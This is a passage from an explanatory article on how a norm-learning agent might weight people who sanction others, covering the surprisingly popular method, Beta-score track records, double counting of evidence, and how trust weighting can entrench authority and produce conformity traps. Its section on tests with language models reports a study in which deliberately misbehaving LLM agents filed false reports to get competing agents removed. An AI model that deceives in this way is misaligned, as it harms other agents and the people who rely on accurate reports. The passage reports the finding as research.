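One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most respondents wrongly said "yes" and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said "no" probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be in the minority. The share of "no" votes was therefore higher than predicted, which made "no" the "surprisingly popular" answer.

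Prelec and colleagues explain the method by imagining two possible worlds. In the real one, where Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% of people say yes, while in the other, where it is, 90% do. If respondents know both figures but not which world they are in, they will predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote of 60% will therefore be lower than predicted, even though it is a majority. The proof assumes that respondents share the same background knowledge, reason correctly from it, and receive private clues that are independent of one another given the true answer.

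They tested the method on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The improvement was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge.

The art test shows how the surprisingly popular method deals with shared information. Everyone knows that expensive artworks are rare, and a majority vote counts this common knowledge once for every respondent. When an artwork was worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The method corrected this bias toward low prices by requiring only about 25% of the votes to select a high price.

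The method also doesn't need information about each respondent's role or reputation. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that Seung considers the method democratic because it does not assume in advance who has special knowledge.

### Whether the method works for norms

Prelec and colleagues say their method can handle unverifiable questions, such as historical or legal disputes, but their proof requires that a right answer exists and that people's votes are evidence about it. Whether a norm meets these conditions depends on what the learner asks.

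| Question | What makes an answer right | Use the surprisingly popular answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the council still ban music after dark? | The council's records | Yes, if some visitors may know of a change |
| Would most visitors object to music tonight? | The visitors' actual attitudes | Perhaps, if respondents have independent clues |
| Do you object to music after dark? | Each person's own attitude | No, count the answers |

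The method is most useful for questions like the one about the council. Suppose the council lifted its ban last month, and 65% of visitors still say it applies but predict that 85% will say so. The surprisingly popular answer is that the ban no longer applies, which the learner can check against the records.

Asking people about their own attitudes is different, because the count of honest answers already shows how widely the group endorses the norm. If 60% of visitors object to music but they predict that 80% will, the surprisingly popular answer is "no objection", even though most visitors object. The gap is still worth recording because it shows that visitors overestimate support. Prelec and colleagues collected some data of this kind when they asked people whether they liked each artwork and how many others would, but they did not use those responses in their paper.

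The method's performance is harder to predict when people report on one another's attitudes. If some visitors have heard friends admit in private that they enjoy the music, their answers could show that the objections are less widespread than they seem. But if everyone has seen only public enforcement, as in the population Centola and colleagues modelled, nearly everyone will say that most people object and will expect others to say the same, so no answer will be surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues accept that the method can fail when the evidence is misleading.

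The method can also exaggerate a minority norm. If the 20 Sunday regulars say that talking by the pond is wrong, and respondents predicted that only 5% would say so, "wrong" becomes the surprisingly popular answer for the whole park. The learner should ask each group separately.

### Choosing the observers

A learner could choose observers and collect their judgements as follows:

1. Look for people with separate vantage points, such as those who visit at different hours, use different parts of the park and belong to different circles. Include a few who have close friends there. Centola and colleagues cite a study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives by Kitts, who found that close ties made people's beliefs about a norm more accurate because members admitted violations to their friends.
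2. Leave out anyone with a stake in the dispute. This includes the sanctioner, the target, their friends and rivals, and anyone who would gain from the rule.
3. Describe the act without saying whether anyone punished it or who did. Otherwise the observer may simply defer to the warden.
4. Collect each judgement privately, before the observers discuss the case. Ask separately what they think of the act and what they expect others to do about it.
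5. Ask how they know. Count people who rely on the same source as one observer, and leave out any who learned the rule from the sanctioner whose weight is in question.

Suppose nine visitors say that cycling on the path is wrong, and each is right 75% of the time. If the learner treated them as independent, their answers would multiply the odds of a norm by 3^9, or nearly 20,000. But four of them learned the rule from the warden whose scolding the learner is trying to check, and two others are a couple who always give the same opinion. That leaves the equivalent of four independent observers, who multiply the odds by 81.

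## Combining the three weights in one learner

A sanctioner's role and record both help the learner decide how far to trust their scoldings. The observers' judgements are evidence about the act itself, and would be useful even if nobody had been scolded. A learner that has all three should therefore combine the role with the record and turn the result into a likelihood ratio for the scolding before adding the observers' judgements.

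None of the norm learners described so far combines all three weights. The procedure below is an untested proposal, and the figures that follow are worked examples.

1. Express the sanctioner's role as a number of imaginary past cases, some upheld and some overturned.
2. Add the real cases from the sanctioner's record.
3. Convert the resulting score into a likelihood ratio, using the share of violations among the steps the sanctioner watches.
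4. Multiply the prior odds of the norm by that ratio.
5. Ask the observers, allow for any dependence between them, and multiply the odds again.
6. Before each multiplication, trace where the evidence came from and leave out anything that has already counted.

### From role and record to one likelihood ratio

Beta scores make the first two steps easy because a starting estimate has the same form as a record. Beta(8,2) starts a warden as if eight of their sanctions had been upheld and two overturned, which gives a score of 0.8. An unknown visitor starts at Beta(1,1), a score of 0.5.

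Suppose the newcomer then checks fifteen sanctions from each of them. Three of the warden's were justified, and twelve of the visitor's. With a base rate of 10%, the weights change places:

| | Start | Ratio at the start | After fifteen checks | Score | Ratio now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warden | Beta(8,2) | 36 | Beta(11,14) | 0.44 | 7 |
| Visitor | Beta(1,1) | 9 | Beta(13,4) | 0.76 | 29 |

*Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009) describes this kind of revision as a weighted average of an old trust value and new reputation data, and equates it with a Bayesian update. The two match only when the weights correspond to numbers of cases. In the warden's score, the starting value of 0.8 has a weight of ten cases and the record of 0.2 has a weight of fifteen, so the average of 0.44 is also the Bayesian answer.

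The number of imaginary cases therefore matters as much as the starting score. Beta(80,20) also starts the warden at 0.8, but the same poor record would lower the score only to 0.72, which leaves a ratio of 23. The newcomer should choose the number of cases according to how much wardens differ from one another. Beta(8,2) suits a park where the share of justified sanctions typically varies by about 12 percentage points between wardens, and Beta(80,20) suits one where it varies by about 4. If the newcomer doesn't know how much wardens differ, a small number is safer because a real record will soon outweigh it.

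The visitor's starting value matters less. If the newcomer had started the visitor at the base rate to avoid overrating strangers, the visitor's ratio would now be 23 instead of 29.

### Adding the observers

The visitor now scolds someone for cycling on the path. The newcomer had put the probability of a norm against this at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The scolding multiplies the odds by 29 and raises the probability to 61%. The newcomer then asks three other people, who all say that cycling there is wrong. Each of them is right 80% of the time, so each answer alone would multiply the odds by 4.

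| How the three answers are related | Together they multiply the odds by | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 99% |
| Correlation of 0.5, by the scaling formula | 8 | 92% |
| Correlation of 0.5, by an exact model | 6.3 | 91% |
| All three repeat one person | 4 | 86% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the formula for dependent observers counts three people as 1.5, and 4 to the power of 1.5 is 8. This is an approximation. The exact figure is 6.3 if all three repeat one person's opinion half the time and judge independently the other half.

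*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) provides another check on the approximation. Its simple worlds have a hidden yes-or-no state and two sources, each giving three reports that are each right 65% of the time. When all three reports from a source agreed, they were worth exactly 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.27 at 0.6. The scaling formula gives 1.88 and 1.36, overstating the evidence in both cases.

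A learner can also discount related reports too much. Shao and colleagues told language models to count each source only once, a common remedy for double counting. When the three reports from a source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 test worlds, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction hurt accuracy at correlations of 0 and 0.3 and improved it at 0.6 and 1. The newcomer should therefore treat three friends as one observer only if they repeat one another.

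### How one fact can count twice

The same fact can reach the learner as part of a role, a record and a consensus. Suppose a new warden starts with a ratio of 36, and the park office then reviews fifteen of the warden's fines and upholds them all. If the office always believes wardens, it would have upheld the fines whatever had happened, so the correct ratio is still 36. A learner that entered these reviews as a record would raise the warden to Beta(23,2), with a ratio of about 104. The warden's weight would nearly triple because the office trusts wardens, which the starting estimate already represented.

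Consensus can also be counted twice. The 92% in the cycling example is reasonable if the newcomer checked the visitor's record against posted rules or careful rulings. If the newcomer instead graded those fifteen sanctions by asking the same three people who now condemn the cyclist, the record measures how often the visitor agrees with them, and it will look excellent if all four share the same prejudices. In the worst case, the visitor's scolding adds nothing to what the three have already said, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of the norm is 30%.

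The right answer will usually fall between 30% and 92%, depending on how well the three people judged the earlier cases. The newcomer can avoid most of the problem by asking one group to grade past sanctions and another to judge the present act. This doesn't help if both groups learned their views from the same person.

A learner can even use a sanction as evidence for a norm, then use that norm to judge the same sanction justified. If the visitor scolds ten cyclists and the newcomer becomes convinced and records all ten scoldings as justified, the visitor's ratio rises from 29 to 52 without any outside check. The learner should leave a sanction it has used as evidence for a norm out of the record until other evidence confirms the norm.

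Researchers have studied these problems in subjective logic, a formal system for opinions that include a measure of uncertainty. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) describes several ways to combine opinions, suited to different kinds of dependence between sources. Cumulative fusion adds up the evidence from all sources, while averaging fusion averages it. According to *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007), cumulative fusion is equivalent to Bayesian updating and assumes independent observers, such as people who watched during different periods. It also changes an opinion combined with itself, so it inflates repeated evidence.

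The newcomer can apply this distinction to reports about the visitor. If two regulars watched in different weeks and each reported 12 justified scoldings and 3 unjustified ones, the newcomer should add the reports to get 24 and 6. If they watched the same 15 scoldings, the newcomer should average the reports and keep 12 and 3.

A learner can also count its trust in a reporter twice. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) shows that the usual discounting rule in subjective logic does this when one reporter supplies several pieces of evidence. The discounting formula of Jøsang and Ismail has a similar weakness. If a regular with a perfect history of eight reports describes ten of a warden's sanctions at once, the formula adds the equivalent of four cases to the warden's record. If the regular reports them one at a time, it adds 7.3. The alternative rule in the 2014 paper multiplies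 all of a reporter's evidence by a factor that depends only on trust in that reporter, so dividing a report makes no difference.

### When role, record and observers conflict

The next table shows the probability of a shared norm after one scolding, again starting from 5%. The three observers have a correlation of 0.5, and they are as likely to excuse a wrong act as to condemn an acceptable one. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds by 8, and their disagreement divides them by 8.

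| Who scolds | Nobody else asked | Observers agree | Observers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| New warden, no record | 65% | 94% | 19% |
| Warden, 3 of 15 justified | 27% | 75% | 4% |
| Visitor, 12 of 15 justified | 61% | 92% | 16% |

If a warden's role and record conflict, the newcomer should gradually come to rely on the record over the role, but should also ask why they differ. If Beta(8,2) described wardens correctly, only about one in 600 would have as few as three of fifteen sanctions upheld. The person may be an impostor, may receive a share of the fines, or may have been enforcing rules that the graders didn't know. If all twelve overturned sanctions concerned dogs, the newcomer should lower the warden's weight only for sanctions about dogs.

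The case is less clear when a sanctioner with a good record disagrees with the observers. If the reliable visitor scolds a cyclist and three people see nothing wrong, the probability of a norm is 16%, still about three times what it was before. The visitor may personally dislike bicycles, belong to a group with its own norm, or know about a new rule. Before dismissing the scolding, the newcomer can ask the visitor for a reason and find out whether anyone else in the visitor's circle objects.

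When an official and the observers disagree, the learner's separate estimates of enforcement and endorsement should diverge. If three visitors see nothing wrong with cycling, the probability of a shared norm against it is only 19% after a new warden scolds a cyclist, but the warden can still fine the next cyclist.

### Products, rankings and joint models

A simpler learner could give each sanctioner a score between 0 and 1 for role, record and consensus, then multiply the three. If the observers all agreed, the warden would get 0.8 × 0.2 × 1, or 0.16, and the visitor would get 0.5 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.40. The order is right in this case, but the method penalizes sanctioners for having more good evidence. A warden who scores 0.8 on all three gets 0.51, less than the 0.8 given to a warden scored on role alone. A single zero also makes the whole product zero, even if it comes from one unlucky case.

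Multiplying a sanctioner's scores for role, reputation and consensus is more useful for deciding when to act than for estimating whether a norm exists, and the learner should not treat the product as a probability. If a mistaken action would be serious, such as wrongly reporting someone to the police, the learner may reasonably require the sanctioner to score well on all three.

Another option is a strict ranking, in which the learner follows the top source and consults the next only if the first is missing. This method is easy to explain. With role at the top, a crowd of fake accounts cannot outvote an official, and the method suits questions that an office has the power to settle, such as whether the council has closed a path. But the learner would also ignore an official's poor record, so the warden would outrank the visitor however many of the warden's fines turned out to be unjustified.

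A joint probability model avoids these faults by estimating everything the learner doesn't know together, including whether the norm exists, how reliable the sanctioner is, whether the role is genuine, whether the sanctioner has a private motive, and which observers share a source. The model could also include the target's reputation, which Cranefield and colleagues proposed as a source of information about sanctioners. Each observation then changes all of these estimates. If three independent observers reject the visitor's complaint, for example, the learner becomes less confident in both the norm and the visitor.

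The six-step procedure is a shortcut for such a model, and gives nearly the same answer if the learner has good estimates of each person's reliability and has removed the shared evidence. The full model is worth the extra work when the sources conflict or when the same people appear as sanctioners, graders and observers. But it requires the learner to specify how these people influence one another. If the learner treats copied opinions as independent, the full model will produce the same false confidence as simply multiplying the weights.

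### Tests with language models

Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested parts of this design in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, which studied whether a record can protect a community from dishonest sanctioners. They ran three simulations in which language-model agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbot services or shared a fishery. Half the agents were well behaved, and any agent could report another for breaking the rules.

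In the simplest version, every report led to the removal of its target, and badly behaved agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, this version removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt had created the bad agents in those simulations by fine-tuning a model on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice. The best alternative kept a reliability score for each agent and increased the penalty for repeated misbehaviour. It removed the same share of bad agents but half the share of good ones.

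These results support the use of track records when sanctioners have a reason to lie. However, Ye and Steinhardt told the agents what the norms were, so they tested enforcement, not norm learning. A norm learner should be careful about copying the escalating penalties. Counting one false report as several may deter lying, but the score then no longer estimates how often the person is right, so the learner can't convert it into a likelihood ratio.

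The fishery was an exception. The fine-tuned bad agents there filed mostly accurate reports, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch. An agent's bad conduct is therefore not a reliable reason to ignore its sanctions, although the EMIL-I-A architecture applies a similar test by counting punishments only from "consistent" agents.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) studied newcomers that did have to discover a norm. A small language model joined two others in debating difficult exam questions. The two established members followed a hidden norm, shared their reasoning only with those who followed it too, and answered "No response." when the newcomer broke it. Wynn and colleagues used 48 arbitrary norms so that the newcomer could not rely on what it had learned in training. Examples include using a lightning-bolt emoji, writing fewer than 30 words,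 and replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal".

Memory alone was not enough. A newcomer that could look back at its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norms, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. Even a frontier model, Claude Sonnet, did little better in this condition. Wynn and colleagues then added a normative module, a separate component that edits the newcomer's answer to fit the group's norm. They tested four versions:

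- Direct Edit rewrites the answer to resemble the established members' messages, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first writes down a rule and then applies it.
- Contrastive compares messages that follow the norm with messages that the group refused to answer.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each established member believes the norm to be, and how strongly that member seems to be teaching or enforcing it.

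The modules helped considerably, but performance depended on the norm and on the model that ran the module. Direct Edit performed best, with an average compliance rate of 61%. Across all modules, newcomers followed norms that needed only a small insertion 61% of the time, but followed norms that required a word an exact number of times only 17% of the time. Some of these failures may reflect poor counting rather than poor norm learning, since a model can learn that it must use "true" exactly twice and still miscount.

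The Theory of Mind module comes closest to weighting individual members. When it combines their supposed beliefs, it is instructed to give more weight to members who are strongly teaching the norm. But the ratings of teaching strength describe how actively a member transmits the norm, not how often that member is right. The module also receives the members' messages pooled, without speakers' names, so it has little basis for telling members apart. In a smaller test with six norms, it achieved 20% compliance, compared with 2% for Infer + Edit. Results varied greatly between norms, and Wynn and colleagues ran each norm only once.

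They also gave the established members personal habits that the group did not enforce. One might always include a star, while the norm required only a lightning bolt. Newcomers copied these habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy them most. One Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt but added the star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" to its rule. Modules that took refusals into account copied the habits somewhat less.

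The problem persisted even when copying the habits made it harder to answer. Wynn and colleagues limited answers to 200 words and introduced habits such as opening with a sonnet, which left little room for the answer. Newcomers became worse at both following the norm and answering the exam questions, rather than dropping the sonnets and keeping the norm. With the strongest model, both measures fell by more than half.

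This is a failure to separate private behaviour from shared norms, but it does not show whether weighting sanctioners would help. Both established members enforce the same norm, and neither ever refuses an answer out of a grudge or private taste, so the newcomer has no reason to trust one member's refusals more than the other's.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with the same limitation. A newcomer has 200 steps to learn one of 50 arbitrary norms in a simulated place such as a café, where six to ten agents move around. A red cross appears on any agent that breaks the norm, but no particular agent delivers it. The crosses are always correct. The best language model completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. Models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but learned little from seeing others sanctioned, which is the main evidence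 a watching newcomer has.

Experimenters could test weighting in either environment with a few changes. In the debates, one established member could refuse every message that lacked its favourite symbol, while the others enforced the shared norm. The experimenters would label each refusal with the member's name, give each member a role and a checkable record, and compare newcomers that use this information with newcomers that count every refusal equally.

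## How weighting can entrench those who already hold authority

The weights a learner gives to sanctioners affect which norms it believes in, and those beliefs affect which later sanctions it regards as justified. If it then updates the weights from those judgements, it can keep confirming its starting assumptions. When this happens, existing authority becomes entrenched, because a sanctioner's authority raises its weight and that weight protects its authority, whether or not its sanctions match shared norms.

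### The feedback loop in numbers

The following model is an untested worked example. Suppose a warden and a visitor watch the same acts, and each time one of them scolds the person who acted while the other says that person did nothing wrong. The learner starts the warden at a score of 0.6 and the visitor at 0.4, and treats each score as if it came from ten past cases. It has no other evidence about the acts, so it believes whoever has the higher score. It then records that person's judgement as correct and the other's as a mistake.

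| Disagreements so far | Warden / visitor, graded by the learner's own belief | Warden / visitor, graded by an outside check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 0.36 / 0.64 |
| 90 | 0.96 / 0.04 | 0.33 / 0.67 |

In the middle column, the warden ends up credited with 96 correct judgements out of 100. Six of these are imaginary, and the learner awarded the other 90. The scores would be the same even if the warden had been wrong every time. The last column assumes a panel reviews each act without knowing who said what, and finds the visitor right in 70% of cases.

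These scores strongly affect what the learner believes next. If half of the disputed acts are really wrong, dividing a score by one minus that score gives the likelihood ratio for a scolding. The warden's ratio rises from 1.5 to 24. The visitor's falls from 0.67 to 0.04, so the learner now takes a scolding from the visitor as strong evidence that the act is allowed.

The starting gap can be arbitrary. If both sanctioners had started at 0.5 and the learner had tossed a coin to settle their first disagreement, the winner of the toss would also have won the other 89 disagreements and finished at 0.95.

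More careful grading slows the process but doesn't stop it. At the start, the learner could calculate a 69% chance that the warden is right (0.6² against 0.4²) and credit the warden with 0.69 of a case instead of a whole one. That is still more than 0.6, so the warden's score rises, reaching 0.89 after 90 rounds. Even a full joint probability model, which estimates the truth about each act and both people's reliability together, estimates the warden's reliability at about 0.96 if it starts from the same assumptions. Under this model, 90 disagreements in a row suggest that one person is nearly always right and the other nearly always wrong, and the starting scores make it more likely that the warden is the one who is right. A better calculation can't make up for the learner's lack of evidence about who is right.

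An outside check works much better early than late. If the panel reviews every case from the beginning, the visitor catches up with the warden after about five disagreements. If it starts after 90 rounds of self-grading, the visitor needs about 230 more. Occasional checks may never be enough, because if the learner keeps grading the unchecked cases by its own belief, the panel has to review more than five in seven cases for the visitor to overtake the warden in the long run.

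*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) distinguishes models that use outcomes to update trust in a source from models that use the agent's own beliefs. In the simulation notes in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, Merdes (2018) gives the example of a pregnancy test, whose reliability people can eventually judge by comparing its predictions with the definite results. A norm against sitting on the grass never produces a definite result, so a norm learner may often grade sanctioners by its own beliefs instead.

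### How trust shields an official from criticism

The loop is stronger when the trusted person is accused. Cranefield and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a form of trust weighting in which a sanctioner who often targets trusted agents loses weight. Suppose the learner expects the warden to comply with norms 98% of the time. The warden rides a bicycle along the path, and a visitor with a likelihood ratio of 27 (eight scoldings upheld, two overturned) objects.

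The learner treats the warden's ride as strong evidence that cycling is allowed, so the ride and the scolding together roughly halve the odds of a norm against cycling. If the learner had put the probability of the norm at 5%, it now puts it at about 3%, even though somebody openly criticised the violation.

Because the learner thinks the norm is unlikely, it records the visitor's scolding as a mistake, and the visitor's ratio drops from 27 to 20. After five such objections to the warden's cycling, the ratio is 10, and after ten it is about 6. The lower ratio applies to everything else the visitor says, including fair complaints about people who litter. The learner also records the warden's rides as compliant, which raises its estimate of the warden's compliance above 98%, so the warden's future violations will count for even less.

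Part of this shielding comes from confusing trust in someone's judgment of violations with trust in their own compliance. Someone can be excellent at judging other people's violations and still break the rules, so a high score for accurate scolding is not evidence of compliance. A learner that estimated accuracy and compliance separately would give the warden's riding less benefit of the doubt. But it would still need evidence of whether wardens comply, and if complaints about wardens never count, wardens will always appear to comply.

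In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, badly behaved agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. The proposed penalty for attacks on trustworthy targets would have made this harder. Whether the penalty protects good agents or merely powerful ones depends on how the target earned its trust. If the trust came from checks that the accuser's complaints could not affect, an accusation against that target is more likely to be false. If it came from the learner's earlier decisions to disbelieve accusers, the learner is counting those decisions again.

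### How fear of suspicion reduces independent judgement

Sanctioners who know that criticising a warden will reduce their influence may stop doing it, which removes evidence from one side only. Suppose ten visitors each judge norms correctly 75% of the time, and four think an official's rule is a shared norm while six think it is not. If all ten speak independently, their answers divide the odds that the rule is a shared norm by 9. If five of the six critics keep quiet and the learner ignores their silence, the remaining answers multiply the odds by 27 instead.

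Galindo-Silva (2026), in *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment*, argues that the damage can go further, because people may stop forming judgements of their own. In this model, members of a group first decide whether to maintain their ability to assess established practice. Maintaining it is a burden, and others can see who does so, because people who think for themselves ask officials to justify routines. Later, if the routine is wrong for the situation, those who maintained the ability decide whether to act on their own judgement.

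Onlookers see the question but not the motive. Some questions come from sincere members and others from people who are hostile or want attention. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a questioner is one of the second group is

q = ν / (ν + αX),

where ν is the rate of hostile questions, X is the share of members who question sincerely, and α scales their visibility. With ν at 0.1 and α at 1 (illustrative values), a questioner is hostile with a probability of 14% if 60% of members question sincerely, and 67% if only 5% do. People stop cooperating with a questioner when q passes a threshold, which is 50% if shunning a sincere person costs them as much as shunning a hostile one gains them.

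A group can therefore settle into either of two lasting patterns. Where questioning is common, it attracts little suspicion and people keep doing it. Where it is rare, each questioner looks like a troublemaker, so fewer people find it worthwhile. Galindo-Silva calls the second pattern a conformity trap. In the paper's numerical benchmark, the tipping point between the two is where about 17% of members keep up independent judgement. A fixed penalty reduces questioning but doesn't create a trap, which requires a penalty that grows as questioners become rarer.

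The model makes several strong assumptions:

- The audience is anonymous, and nobody can connect a questioner with their past conduct.
- Onlookers have correct beliefs about how common sincere questioning is.
- There is a steady supply of hostile questions from outsiders who have no standing to lose.
- Events do not quickly prove a questioner right.

Galindo-Silva proves results within these assumptions and verifies a numerical example, but offers no new data. The first assumption is a poor fit for a learner with reputation scores, because such a learner keeps records of individuals. Informative records would help it distinguish sincere critics from troublemakers and so weaken the trap. But if the learner grades those records by its current beliefs, it counts every dissent as an error, and the two kinds of critic look alike.

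A conformity trap would also be harder to detect than the false consensus that Centola and colleagues simulated. Their agents still privately opposed the norm, which an anonymous survey could in principle reveal. In a conformity trap, most people have no considered opinion to report. Galindo-Silva also shows that, when the audience and its penalties stay the same, observers cannot tell from conduct alone whether people never formed a judgement, have one they would have kept to themselves anyway, or have one they are afraid to act on.

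Recovery is slow for the same reason. Protecting dissenters immediately lets people who already have their own judgement act on it, but the group can regain independent judgement only as fast as members change their habits or new ones replace them. If the park dismissed an overbearing warden tomorrow, a learner that surveyed the visitors next week might still hear little except the warden's rules. Protection also improves decisions only when the independent judgement it frees people to act on is good enough.

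### Evidence that standing reinforces itself

Nobody seems to have tested the whole loop with real sanctioners, but experiments on ratings and popularity have tested parts of it. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied a news site where users vote comments up or down. Their experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, MIT News reports. They altered the ratings of some comments at random, so better writing could not explain any later difference in votes.

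A fake upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment, and raised its final rating by 25% on average. A fake downvote had no such lasting effect, because other users' upvotes cancelled out the further downvotes it attracted. The effect of fake upvotes appeared for comments on politics, culture and society, and business, but not for those on economics, IT, fun or general news.

The false votes caused the effect at least partly by changing people's opinions. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), a summary by one of the researchers, reports that the share of positive votes changed within the same subgroups of users. It reports little evidence that the effect arose because the false votes drew in different voters.

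For sanctions, this supports the half of the loop in which the warden rises. If the park office shows reviewers that a colleague has already upheld a warden's fine, they may be more likely to uphold it too. The experiment gives little support for the half in which the visitor sinks to 0.04, since users corrected unfair negative votes. But those users could read the comment and judge it for themselves. A learner that grades by its own belief has no comparable way to notice that it has treated the visitor unfairly. The site's users also tended to vote positively, and people who deal with punishments may not.

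Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested whether the same starting point can produce different winners. They recruited 14,341 people to a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others were assigned at random to one of eight separate "worlds" and could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every song began with no downloads.

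Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among participants who chose independently, and the same song did well in some worlds and poorly in others. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. The best songs, as measured by popularity among the independent participants, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

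*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, secretly reversed the songs' popularity figures. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not settle into the reversed ranking.

Salganik and colleagues point out that people outside an experiment observe only one history, and a newcomer to the park has the same problem. The most respected sanctioner may be the most accurate, or may be one of several equally accurate people who happened to receive early support, and the newcomer cannot tell which from the present state of the park. The experiment applies less well in two other respects. Musical taste has no correct answer, while a sanctioner can be right or wrong about whether a norm exists. The participants also listened to the songs, which gave them independent information that the learner in the loop lacks. Real gaps between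 sanctioners may therefore stay smaller than 0.96 to 0.04 wherever people can judge the cases for themselves.

Studies of people's standing are closer to the case of sanctioners. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes four field experiments by Arnout van de Rijt and three co-authors. In one, they selected 305 new reviews on the consumer site Epinions that they considered very helpful, and gave a random subset a "very helpful" rating. Two weeks later, those reviews had received an average of 14.9 further positive ratings from other users, compared with 11.4 for the rest. In another, they took 521 of the most productive 1% of Wikipedia editors and gave a random subset an award. A month later, others had given noticeably more awards to the recipients than to the rest.

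The Epinions test is the nearest match, because a review is a judgement and a helpfulness rating grades it. But the reviews were all good to begin with, so the test shows only that luck can rank some reviews above others of equal quality, not that it can keep a bad judge highly ranked.

These advantages also had limits. On the funding site Kickstarter, 32% of projects attracted a later donor when the experimenters gave nothing, 74% when they made one donation, and 87% when they made four. The difference between one donation and four was not statistically significant. On a petition site, a dozen extra signatures had a weak effect. A replication by van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues confirmed the effect but found it small.

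Still, an early success can produce a lasting advantage. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* discusses a study of a European grant competition in which applicants who scored just above the funding threshold later won money at roughly twice the rate of those just below it. A warden who narrowly beat another candidate for the job might gain a similar advantage, although part of it could come from experience in the job.

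### What happens when learners do not weight anyone

Treating every sanctioner alike has the opposite weakness. In the simulation with travelling punishers in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, the agents gave nobody lasting authority, and one society lost both its norms within about 100 steps after the last punisher left.

Savarimuthu and colleagues give two reasons. Some agents who knew the norms moved away, and the new arrivals started with no norms and saw no sanctions to infer them from. Others stayed, but when they ran the inference procedure again, they found no recent sanctions and deleted the norms. In another of the four societies, the only punisher moved away around step 164, and the norm against littering was gone by step 200.

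A former authority could not entrench itself among learners who forget this quickly, but those learners would also forget a valuable norm. Weighting all sanctioners equally had not made the community's norms more democratic either, because the norms depended on whoever was punishing people that week.

Weights would make the same influence last longer. Suppose the learner uses the Bayesian model, a careful warden with a ratio of 98 leaves the park, and the remaining visitors object to one violation in twenty. It then takes about 90 unpunished violations to cancel one of the warden's scoldings, compared with about 23 for a scolding from an irritable visitor with a ratio of 3.3. That persistence is useful if the warden was enforcing a shared norm, but harmful if the warden was enforcing a private preference.

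### Unjust credibility deficits

The person at the other end of the loop, whose score falls to 0.04, loses influence and may also be wronged. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gives the best-known account of this kind of wrong in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). A speaker has a credibility deficit when a hearer believes them less than their evidence deserves. If prejudice causes the deficit, Fricker calls it testimonial injustice. Her main example is Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a black man whom an all-white jury convicts because it will not take his word over a white accuser's.

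Fricker argues that this wrongs people in their capacity as knowers, meaning as people who can pass knowledge to others. It often harms them in practical ways too, such as by leading to a conviction, and the hearer misses out on the truth. Over time, people who are rarely believed may lose confidence in their own judgement and stop developing it. The result would be a shortage of independent judgement, as in Galindo-Silva's model, but with a different cause.

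Fricker reserves the term "testimonial injustice" for credibility deficits that come from prejudice, above all prejudice about social identity, which follows a person from one area of life to another. An honest mistake does not count. A low weight is also not a deficit when the record supports it, as when a newcomer has carefully checked a warden's fines and found most of them unjustified.

A software learner may have no prejudice in Fricker's sense and still pass on someone else's. Suppose the park office has for years dismissed teenagers' complaints without reading them. A learner that sets its starting scores from the office's rulings might give adults 0.6 and teenagers 0.4, even if both groups are equally accurate. The loop starts from these scores, and if the learner then grades each disagreement by its own belief, the teenagers' scores fall, which appears to confirm the office's view.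 Fricker describes prejudice partly as a resistance to contrary evidence, and the loop has the same effect without any ill will.

Discounting people who lack authority also deprives the learner of evidence. If three teenagers judge independently, are each right 80% of the time, and agree that a norm exists, their judgments should multiply the odds of that norm by 64. A learner that assumes each of them is right only 50% of the time leaves the odds unchanged.

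Philosophers disagree about whether excessive credibility is part of the same injustice. Fricker concentrates on credibility deficits. José Medina (2011), in *The Relevance of Credibility Excess in a Proportional View of Epistemic Injustice*, replies that people judge credibility by comparison, so giving some speakers too much is connected with giving others too little. The loop fits Medina's view because the warden's and visitor's scores always add up to 1, so the visitor loses whatever the warden gains. This depends on the two always disagreeing. Where people usually agree, one person's credibility can rise without anyone else's falling.

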